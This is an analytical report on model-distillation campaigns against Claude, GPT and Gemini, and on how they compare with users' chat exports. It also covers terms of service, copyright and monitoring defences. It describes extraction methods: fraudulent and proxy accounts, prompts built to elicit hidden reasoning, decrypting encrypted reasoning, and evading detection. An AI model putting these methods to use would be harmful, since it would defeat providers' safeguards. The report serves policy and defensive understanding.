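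OpenAI renewed the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. According to TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI also alleges DeepSeek wrote programs to collect the replies and sent its queries through third-party services that disguised where they came from.

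The same month, Google's threat-intelligence team described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, mostly for tasks in languages other than English. Google said it noticed the campaign while it was under way. It attributed attacks of this kind to private companies and researchers around the world but didn't name who was responsible for this one, so no specific party had an accusation to answer.

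### Anthropic's two reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's prompts with those of unrelated customers.

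Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and the metadata attached to requests. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product roadmap. Anthropic hasn't released the records, though it says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Its post contains no reply from the accused companies. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data.

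The larger figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
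| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, although Anthropic gives no total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Its prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to fine-tune several generations of its Qwen models.

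These numbers don't measure how many training examples each company obtained. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, including 770,609 requests in ten days. Xiaomi had Claude judge answers and reconstruct the software projects that developers had been working on. An export can't do any of these jobs because it contains only Claude's answers to somebody else's questions.

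### Campaigns that used ordinary users' conversations

The September report also shows that a query campaign can produce data much like an export. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Like an export, the resulting data would have contained ordinary people's questions and Claude's answers, but these users did not know Claude was involved.

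Xiaomi took users' conversations with its MiMo models and submitted them to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one model for free partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use this way. Such effort to get realistic questions suggests that these companies valued ordinary users' tasks.

The closest case to exports is SenseTime's purchase of transcripts of users' conversations with Claude. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. MiniMax apparently went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to collect the conversations. So a market in other people's chats with Claude already exists, but the sellers are intermediaries rather than the users.

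Saved conversations can also contain more than their readable text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reasoning that Claude's API returns with its replies, then got Claude to turn it back into readable text in new sessions. Claude Code's logs probably contain the same encrypted data, so someone with a log might once have been able to recover reasoning that the log's owner never saw. They would also have needed access to Claude, and Anthropic says it is introducing new defences against the method.

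### The US government's advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused China in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI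 development.

The advisory links Moonshot's Kimi K2 to data from GPT-4o and its Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5. It says that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. The companies' access routes were similar to those Anthropic describes, but also included premium subscriptions that teams of developers bought in bulk and shared.

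Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so neither model can have contributed to the original version. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

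The advisory and Anthropic's report don't fully agree about Moonshot either. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu eventually gave up. The agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. The agencies may have had information from other sources, but an outsider can't tell which account is more accurate.

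Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to companies doing it covertly and in breach of the providers' terms.

### How much the campaigns helped

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3 models, was sceptical of the larger claims when Anthropic published its first report. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He took the 16 million exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot more seriously. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total would be 150 to 400 billion, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert still didn't consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success.

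One of his reasons is that more data from a stronger model doesn't reliably produce a better student. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's replies unexpectedly make the student worse, and finding out which replies help is a research problem. This fits the experiments on ShareGPT and WildChat, in which the stronger teacher often didn't produce the better student. Another is that the best models now depend on large-scale RL, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and text from Claude can't replace them.

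This second argument is weaker than it looks. Javaheri and colleagues found that small models learned more from RL when they had first trained on a teacher's reasoning, so distillation and RL may be complementary. Lambert also wrote before the September report, in which DeepSeek's count was 80 times higher than in February. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says, without giving measurements, that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the data contains little about them. If that's true, removing those subjects from exported chats would not be enough to prevent these gains.

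Lambert also pointed out that American developers do something similar. In his view, training on synthetic data from any model you don't own is arguably distillation. Ai2 used cloud credits and its share of a supercomputer to generate such data for Olmo 3. Academics and open-model developers in the United States used to worry that this broke the providers' terms, but by late 2024 most had stopped worrying, and no provider had taken action against the smaller developers.

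### Query budgets and data budgets

Libon and colleagues define two budgets for anyone who wants to distil a model, which help explain how a query campaign differs from a collection of exports. The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls they can make to the teacher, which depends on their money and how well they can get around the provider's limits. The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts they have. Asking the same question ten times therefore uses ten calls from the query budget but only one prompt from the data budget.

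The two budgets matter separately because a collector can trade one against the other. The collector has to choose the most promising prompts if Q is smaller than D, but can repeat some of them if Q is larger, for instance when the first answer was wrong.

Suppose a collector has 5,000 maths problems with known answers, and the teacher solves each of them 60% of the time, independently on every attempt. With 5,000 calls, the collector gets about 3,000 correct solutions. If the collector then repeats only the problems that the teacher got wrong, up to three more times, the expected number of calls is

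`5,000 + 2,000 + 800 + 320 = 8,120`

and the expected number of correct solutions is

`5,000 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 4,872`

An extra 3,120 calls have produced almost 1,900 more correct solutions from the same 5,000 problems. The recipient of an export with those problems would have about 3,000 correct solutions and 2,000 wrong ones, with no further attempts to choose from. It probably wouldn't have the answers either, so it would have to work out which solutions were wrong before removing them.

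In these terms, an export gives its holder a data budget but no query budget. The holder can filter and edit the replies, which Libon and colleagues treat as free, but can't ask the teacher a follow-up question or try a harder version of the same problem. A company could send the exported prompts to the teacher again, as Xiaomi did with its own users' conversations, but that would be a query campaign, with the same need for accounts and risk of detection. It could also send them to its own model or an open one and avoid the dispute.

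The company can influence which exports it receives, but not what they contain. A coding assistant that offers to import old chats will mostly attract programmers, and a data marketplace could pay more for legal or medical conversations. Choosing subjects this way is still far less precise than sending the prompts Anthropic describes, some of which arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different wording, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

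### How many donors would match a campaign

The following estimate of how many people would have to hand over their exports to equal one of these campaigns uses illustrative figures, not measurements. If a donor's export contains 300 conversations with four exchanges each, and the recipient can use 10% of them, each donor supplies 300 × 4 × 0.10 = 120 usable exchanges. A company would then need 1,250 donors to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report, about 133,000 to match the 16 million exchanges of all three companies, and about 1.6 million to match the 190 million in the September report.

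The usable share is the least certain of these assumptions, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Usable share | Usable exchanges per donor | Donors to match 150,000 | Donors to match 16 million | Donors to match 190 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 12,500 | 1.3 million | 15.8 million |
| 5% | 60 | 2,500 | 267,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10% | 120 | 1,250 | 133,000 | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 600 | 250 | 26,700 | 317,000 |
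| 100% | 1,200 | 125 | 13,300 | 158,000 |

A recipient that wanted only code and mathematics would be near the 10% row, since these made up almost 13% of opening prompts in WildChat, before removing repeats and poor answers. If it wanted only hard problems, the usable share might be below 1%. If it wanted its model to chat like Claude, it could use most of what it received, but it would need far fewer than 16 million exchanges. LMSYS's student models got most of their eventual gain in conversational ability from 3,000 conversations, which ten of these donors could supply.

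The fraudulent accounts in the February report (bottom row) averaged about 670 exchanges each, a little more than half of what one donor's export contains. Collecting the same number of exchanges from unfiltered exports would therefore take fewer donors than the campaign used accounts. However, the campaign's exchanges were more useful for distillation because the companies had chosen nearly all the prompts for their own purposes.

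Whether these numbers are realistic depends on who is collecting the exports. Gemini has hundreds of millions of users, so 1.6 million imports would involve a small fraction of them, and Google's upload limits wouldn't prevent it. Fewer imports would be needed if they came from heavy users. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 people with 500 to 5,000 conversations each would supply 2 to 20 million usable exchanges, and the upper end exceeds the February total. A start-up or a volunteer project would struggle to find even 1,250 people willing to share their private chats. Any collector would also find it hard to match Alibaba's speed. At its peak, one of Alibaba's accounts collected as many exchanges in a day and a half as the donor's whole export contains.

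### Why equal counts don't mean equal value

In a chat export, an "exchange" is one user message and the model's reply. But Anthropic seems to use the word for a request to its API, since it describes Xiaomi's campaign as more than 400,000 requests in one place and over 400,000 exchanges in another. A coding agent normally sends a new request after each tool result, so one user message can lead to many requests.

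The coding sessions in SWE-chat average more than 120 prompts and tool calls each, about as many as there are usable exchanges in the donor's entire chat export. If each prompt or tool call counts as one exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, which targeted agentic coding, could correspond to little more than 100,000 sessions. AgentLogs, a collection of logs from GitHub's cloud agent that anyone can download, already contains roughly 200,000 tasks carried out by Claude models. If each task took 60 tool calls, about half the SWE-chat average, the total would be about 12 million. By this count, agent logs come much closer in size to a query campaign than chat exports do.

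Chat exports look much smaller when measured in tokens rather than exchanges. The 3,000 long ShareGPT conversations that Zheng and colleagues selected contained 4.8 million tokens, or 1,600 each. At four exchanges per conversation, each exchange has 400 tokens, compared with 10,000 to 25,000 in Lambert's Interconnects estimate. The 133,000 donors who match the February campaigns in exchanges would therefore provide about 6 billion tokens, compared with 150 to 400 billion from the campaigns. Matching the campaigns in tokens would take roughly 3 to 8 million donors. The gap is probably smaller, because replies have grown longer since 2023. Lambert's range is also a guess, and if it counts the same context again at every step of an agent's session, it overstates how much new text the companies obtained.

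The content also differs. The companies in Anthropic's reports concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, while most WildChat users wanted help with writing. The companies also tried hard to get Claude's full reasoning. One tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would reveal it, then used the successful ones at scale. A chat export contains at most a summary of the reasoning, which may be much less useful on problems harder than school maths.

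A query campaign can also switch to a new model soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A donor who exports a year of chats on the day of a release has no replies from the new model.

Exports do have some advantages over query campaigns. They include users' reactions to the replies, which bulk prompting doesn't produce. This may partly explain why Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi used real conversations. Exported replies are also the ones that paying customers received. The three US agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so a campaign may collect answers deliberately made less useful. A provider can't do the same to exported replies without giving ordinary users worse answers.

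This advantage could grow as campaigns become harder to run. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the same reduction applied to the 190 million exchanges, 1.9 to 19 million would remain, and 16,000 to 158,000 of the illustrative donors could match them. But this comparison may make exports look more useful than they are. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens has fallen 10 to 100 times. Distillers may still be getting plenty of final answers, and exports are least able to replace the reasoning.

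## Terms of service: what they forbid and whom they bind

Anthropic's complaint about the query campaigns is based partly on its terms of service, which forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's replies. OpenAI and Google have similar clauses, known as output restrictions. In a query campaign, the company that trains the model also obtains the accounts, so it has usually accepted the terms itself or paid somebody who did. With an exported history, the user accepted the terms, but somebody else trains the model.

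### What each provider forbids

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, individuals own the replies that ChatGPT writes for them but may not use them "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI doesn't define "compete". A general chatbot competes with ChatGPT, and a program that sorts a shop's emails presumably doesn't, but a small open model from a university might or might not count as a competitor. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ownership clause and restriction, though OpenAI adds there that it doesn't intend to limit consumers' statutory rights.

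The restriction doesn't mention giving replies to somebody else. The same list forbids users to "assist anyone" to reverse engineer OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have banned helping others here too, but didn't. A user who uploads an export to Gemini to keep their old chats is probably not using them to develop a model, even if Google later does. A user who hands over the file so that a rival can train on it has a weaker argument that they are complying. OpenAI also forbids extracting replies automatically, which shouldn't affect the download OpenAI provides but could cover a browser script that copies chats one by one.

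Users don't own everything in the file either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude ChatGPT's voice recordings from the rights that pass to the user. They also state that text retrieved from a connected app belongs to neither the user nor OpenAI, and that code may be covered by someone else's open-source licence.

OpenAI's agreement for businesses and developers is more precise about what counts as competing. The May 2025 version lets customers train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. It also lets them customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026.

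Anthropic's rules differ slightly across several documents. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), dated 8 October 2025 and unchanged when ConductAtlas captured them a year later, forbid people to use Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" AI models. The *Usage Policy*, which also covers businesses, is stricter and forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, whether or not the model competes with Claude.

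Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more permissive. It allows developers to use outputs to train tools for sentiment analysis, search or summarisation, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is the usual way to build a sentiment classifier from Claude's answers, so a developer who wants to be safe would have to ask Anthropic whether this is allowed.

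Anthropic does address people who pass replies on. According to the same help article, supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model is also a violation. The contracts are less clear. The consumer terms forbid helping another person "to access or use" Anthropic's services for a banned purpose, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in effect since June 2025, forbid supporting a third party's attempt to "access the Services to build a competing product". But someone who trains on an exported file doesn't need to access Claude. Anthropic could reply that the user accessed Claude to produce the file, but most users did so to get help with an essay or a bug, not to train a model.

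Google's restriction is the broadest. Its terms, last updated on 5 May 2026 and quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use*, forbid users from abusing its services by "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models". As worded, the clause would cover any machine learning model, including a spam filter, although ConductAtlas summarises it as a ban on competing models.

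xAI, the maker of Grok, now calls itself SpaceXSI. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* banned using Grok's output to develop models or services that compete with xAI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, leave the list of banned conduct to a separate Acceptable Use Policy and forbid helping another person to break it. Users own Grok's output, but SpaceXSI excludes "system metadata and logs" from its definition of output and claims all usage data for itself. Someone who wants to publish a Grok agent log might therefore own the replies in it but not the technical records around them.

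| Terms | Who owns the replies | Training they forbid | Passing replies to a trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer, 1 January 2026 | User | Models that compete with OpenAI | The clause doesn't mention it |
| Anthropic, consumer, 8 October 2025 | User, subject to compliance with the terms | Competing products; under the Usage Policy, any AI model without authorization | A violation according to Anthropic, though the contract is less clear |
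| Google, 5 May 2026 | Google has said since 2024 that it doesn't claim ownership | Any machine-learning model | The clause doesn't mention it |
| SpaceXSI, consumer, 27 October 2026 | User | Left to a separate policy; earlier terms covered competing models | Users may not help others break the policy |

Some developers allow distillation. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it chose the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and stated that people could train other models on R1's output. Meta has allowed training on the output of its Llama models since Llama 3.1 in July 2024, provided that the new model's name begins with "Llama". Exported conversations with these models therefore come with few restrictions or none. (A few of DeepSeek's replies may really be Claude's, if Anthropic is right that DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests.)

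### One export, three parties

Suppose a ChatGPT user in Ohio posts their exported conversations on a website for datasets, and a start-up that has never used ChatGPT downloads them and trains a rival chatbot on them.

The user accepted OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT. They own the replies and didn't train anything, so they probably haven't broken those terms. Even if an arbitrator disagreed, OpenAI would have to show what it lost through one person's chats, and its most practical response would be to close the account. A Claude user faces slightly more risk, because Anthropic's consumer terms require users who break them to cover the company's losses and legal fees. Anthropic limits its own liability to six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. It seems unlikely to pursue somebody for switching to another assistant, especially since it offers the export itself.

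The website has an agreement with the user, which normally requires the user to have the right to publish the file. The website has made no promise to OpenAI about the file. OpenAI could ask the website to remove it, but the usual legal tool is a copyright notice, which would require OpenAI to hold a copyright in the file.

The start-up has made no promise to OpenAI either, and two parties can't normally use a contract to impose duties on a third who never agreed to it. The classic American example is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online anyway. Nobody could copyright the listings, but a federal appeals court enforced the licence against him. The court added that contracts generally bind only their parties and "strangers may do as they please", so the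 licence would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc on the street.

Unlike terms of service, copyright binds everyone. Somebody who finds a novel on the street can't print copies of it, and a company that downloads open-source software has to follow the licence even if it never signed one, because without the licence it would have no right to copy the code. An output restriction binds people who never agreed to it only if the provider also holds a right in the text.

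Eric Hartford, who makes open models such as Dolphin, applies this reasoning to datasets in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*. He argues that OpenAI's restriction binds only the user who generated the replies, and that this user can publish them under a permissive licence for anyone to train on. Hartford isn't writing as a lawyer, but his first claim is ordinary contract law. The second is less certain, because a user who offers replies under a licence that expressly permits commercial model training may be inviting the use that OpenAI prohibits. The licence also adds little if nobody owns a copyright in the replies. A recipient is free of OpenAI's restriction because they never agreed to it, and the user's licence can't release a recipient who did.

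### Recipients who are also customers

The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K* relies on the same principle to argue that OpenAI's terms don't bind people who merely download the data. This is probably right for the start-up in the example. But many AI developers use ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. LMSYS, for example, tested Vicuna with GPT-4, so it was using OpenAI's service while it developed a chatbot. It also took a more cautious view than the dataset card, and released its demo for non-commercial use only, subject to OpenAI's terms for the data.

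A developer with an OpenAI account has agreed not to use "Output" to develop competing models, but this restriction may not cover other people's chats. OpenAI defines "Output" as what a user receives in response to their own input, and its business agreement adds that responses generated for other users "are not considered Customer's Output". Read literally, the restriction covers replies that the developer's own staff requested, but not chats exported by a stranger. OpenAI could argue that this reading defeats the clause's obvious purpose. American courts often resolve real ambiguities in standard contracts against the company that wrote them, which would favour the developer.

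Anthropic is better protected on this point. Its Usage Policy forbids customers to use "outputs" for training and doesn't specify whose. Under its commercial terms, neither party counts as the drafter, which is meant to keep a court from resolving ambiguities against Anthropic. An AI company that pays for Claude and trains on a stranger's Claude export therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that does the same with ChatGPT.

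Google's clause could bind more companies than either, because the same terms cover Google's services in general. ConductAtlas notes that since April 2026 they have expressly applied to people who aren't signed in. If using a Google service is enough to accept the terms, nearly every AI developer has promised not to train on Gemini's replies, including replies that somebody else exported. A court might reject this reading. American judges are often reluctant to hold people to terms they never clicked to accept, and may not agree that an employee's web search commits an employer to a rule about training data.

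An engineer who has a personal ChatGPT subscription is bound by its terms, but the engineer's employer may not have agreed to any. Large companies may also have negotiated unpublished contracts. Google, for example, accepts Claude exports in Gemini and, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Whether its agreement with Anthropic covers imported chats isn't public.

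If a recipient has an account, the provider can cut off its access without suing. The provider could also seek damages. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but allows them against customers who break the restrictions on use. It also lifts the overall limit on liability, normally a year's payments, for wilful misconduct. A customer that knowingly trained a rival model on the replies it received could therefore owe much more than it had paid.

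Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms list the training restriction among the clauses that survive termination, so a recipient might hope to avoid it by closing its account first. Anthropic's terms also preserve any provision that must survive to fulfil its essential purpose, which an arbitrator could easily apply to the restriction. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such catch-all clause, though closing an account wouldn't excuse an earlier breach. This gap could matter for exports, since many people make them just before they leave.

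### Copyright in the replies

In the United States, OpenAI almost certainly has no copyright in ChatGPT's replies that would let it sue the start-up directly. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the ruling leaves room for works in which a person contributes enough of the expression. The US Copyright Office says prompts alone are generally not enough.

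Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its text, and that copyright doesn't protect methods or functional processes. He compares a student model to someone who attends a professor's lectures and later teaches a shorter course. The comparison fits the finished model better than the training, because a developer has to copy the replies onto its own computers before training on them. If copyright did protect the replies, the developer would need a separate defence for that copying.

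Some countries' copyright laws are broader. Britain's 1988 act, for instance, protects certain computer-generated works that have no human author. OpenAI still wouldn't benefit much, because it transfers whatever rights it has in the replies to the user. If a court found a copyright in an exported conversation, the user would normally own it. Anthropic makes the same transfer to consumers, but "subject to your compliance with our Terms", so where copyright exists, it could claim that a user who broke the terms never received the rights.

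An export also contains the user's own messages, sometimes with an essay or a short story pasted in, and people can own copyright in what they write. The ShareGPT compilers overlooked this when they waived all rights in the dataset. The dataset card lists its curators as "None", and whoever scraped the conversations couldn't give away rights that belonged to thousands of users. A recipient of exports therefore has more reason to fear a copyright claim from the users, or from people whose work those users pasted in, than from OpenAI. An upload form with clear permission from the user, like Google's, removes part of that risk.

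### Trade secrets and inducing a breach

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. OpenAI's weights and training methods surely qualify. Its models' replies fit the definition poorly, because OpenAI sends them to hundreds of millions of people, tells those people they own the replies, and doesn't ask them to keep the replies confidential. Anthropic's commercial terms also weaken a provider's claim, because they classify inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. A secret in a company's Claude logs would therefore normally belong to that company. US federal law also allows people to reverse engineer a lawfully obtained product to discover a secret.

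Whether collecting data is improper can depend on the scale. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a rival might have acted improperly by using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a website, even though any visitor could request a quote. A provider could try the same argument against a query campaign, but it would be harder to use against a collection of exports, because each user asked their own questions and downloaded the answers through the provider's own tool.

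The hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection. Anthropic encrypts it, clearly in an effort to keep it secret, and a recipient that found a way to decrypt the blocks in an exported log would have trouble calling that ordinary use of the file. Summaries the provider chose to display don't have the same protection.

A provider could also accuse the recipient of inducing the user to break a contract. Under California law, which governs most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's American contracts, the provider would have to prove that a valid contract existed, that the recipient knew about it and acted to bring about a breach, that the user broke it, and that the provider was harmed as a result. Knowledge is easy to prove against an AI company, since its own terms often contain the same restriction. The breach is harder to prove, particularly for ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't clearly forbid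 users to share the replies they receive.

The claim gets stronger as the request gets more specific. Google offers its import tool so that people can continue old conversations, and its permission to train comes from its general terms. A broker that advertised payment for Claude transcripts "to train a Claude competitor" would have a much weaker defence, because Anthropic tells its users that supporting such a project breaks its terms. Among the known cases, the best target may be SenseTime, which according to Anthropic bought Claude transcripts from intermediaries. If those intermediaries had accounts with Anthropic, they had promised not to support competitors, and each sale was a deliberate business transaction.

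### When copyright law overrides the contract

Even a promise that someone clearly made may be unenforceable. Contract law is state law, and the US Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. Its purpose is to stop states, or companies using state law, from protecting material that Congress left free to copy.

Courts disagree about how this applies to contracts. The judges in *ProCD* saw little conflict, since a contract, unlike copyright, binds only people who accept it. In 2022, another appeals court ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that its claim was in substance a copyright claim and that federal law overrode it.

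A 2024 ruling against X, formerly Twitter, is a closer parallel to the case of AI replies. X's terms let users keep ownership of their posts, but X sued the data company Bright Data for scraping and selling them. Judge William Alsup rejected the claims about copying because X was trying to control material it didn't own, in effect creating a private copyright system. OpenAI also leaves ownership with its users but restricts how they may use the text. It could point out that X was trying to control copying by anybody, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids one particular use by people who accepted the terms.

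Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that output restrictions are legally doubtful. If a reply has no copyright, the provider may have nothing to license, and preemption may defeat the remaining contract claim. They expect bans on competition to fare worse in court than bans on harmful use. At the time, they knew of providers that had suspended accounts for breaking such terms but of none that had sought damages or a court order. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, but acknowledge that providers would then have fewer ways to prevent harm.

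No published ruling seems to have settled whether a provider can enforce an output restriction against a company that trained on its model's replies. This uncertainty affects customers most, because they agreed to the terms. Against a recipient that never agreed, the provider must first show that the contract applies at all, which is harder to argue.

### Are the restrictions consistent with how AI companies train?

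American AI companies trained their models on books, news articles and web pages, mostly without asking the authors. In court they defend this as fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Many people find it hypocritical that the same companies forbid others to train on their models' output, and DataClaw began as a protest against this.

The US government gave the critics a new example in September 2026. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026), an article on the law and national security website Lawfare, argues that the government took inconsistent positions on AI training that month. On 1 September, the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright case between OpenAI and the New York Times and other publishers. It argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative".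 It added that a duty to license everything would make training impossible and give an advantage to foreign rivals who don't face it. A week later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory against Chinese companies for training on American models' replies.

The AI companies answer that access makes the difference. Anyone can read a public web page, while the Chinese companies, according to Anthropic, used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to get around its limits. Anthropic also defends the restriction on the grounds that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and that customers shouldn't use a service to build its direct competitor.

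A June 2025 ruling that went partly against Anthropic gives some legal support to its view that how a company gets text should be judged separately from what it does with it. Judge Alsup, who also decided the X case, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims.

Fair use is also a defence to a copyright claim and doesn't excuse a breach of contract. OpenAI can therefore consistently argue that copyright law allows it to train on a newspaper article and that a customer who agreed not to train on ChatGPT's replies should keep that agreement. This position is harder to defend when the newspaper's website terms forbid training. If an AI company argues that those terms don't bind it because it only read a public page, a start-up that downloaded a public ChatGPT export can make the same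 argument about OpenAI's terms.

The argument about access is therefore much weaker for exports than for query campaigns. The user had a genuine account, asked real questions and used the provider's own download button. AI companies also accept text written by each other's models. Google forbids training on Gemini's output, but its import terms permit training on ChatGPT's. Anthropic asks new users to paste in a summary written by ChatGPT, and its consumer terms let it train on what users submit unless they opt out.

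The labs' objection to competition holds up better. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware decided that a start-up had no fair-use defence for using a publisher's copyrighted summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search tool. Building a substitute for the publisher's product counted heavily against the start-up, which appealed. A chatbot trained on ChatGPT's replies is a closer substitute for ChatGPT than ChatGPT is for a novel, so the labs can reasonably distinguish training on those replies from training on novels. But Thomson Reuters owned a copyright in its summaries, and OpenAI has none to assert in a user's exported chats.

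## Technical defences and whether they still work after export

A provider may still have technical defences when its contract doesn't bind the company that trains on an exported chat. Libon and colleagues sort these into three levels: monitoring and limiting use of the service, putting hidden marks in replies so that the provider can later recognise a model trained on them, and changing replies so that such a model learns less from them. Monitoring stops at the provider's servers, but marks and changes stay in the text when a user downloads it. They only help if the provider applied them to ordinary users' chats, and some designs are meant only for accounts that look suspicious.

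### Monitoring accounts and traffic

A distillation prompt can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. A consultant might write the same prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it.

Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests into types, to find such patterns and prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. It uses other tools to look for accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and had coordinated timing, which suggested to Anthropic that DeepSeek was dividing the work among them to collect more data and avoid detection. Anthropic also shares technical details of campaigns with other AI labs and cloud providers. It has tightened its checks on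 accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often exploited.

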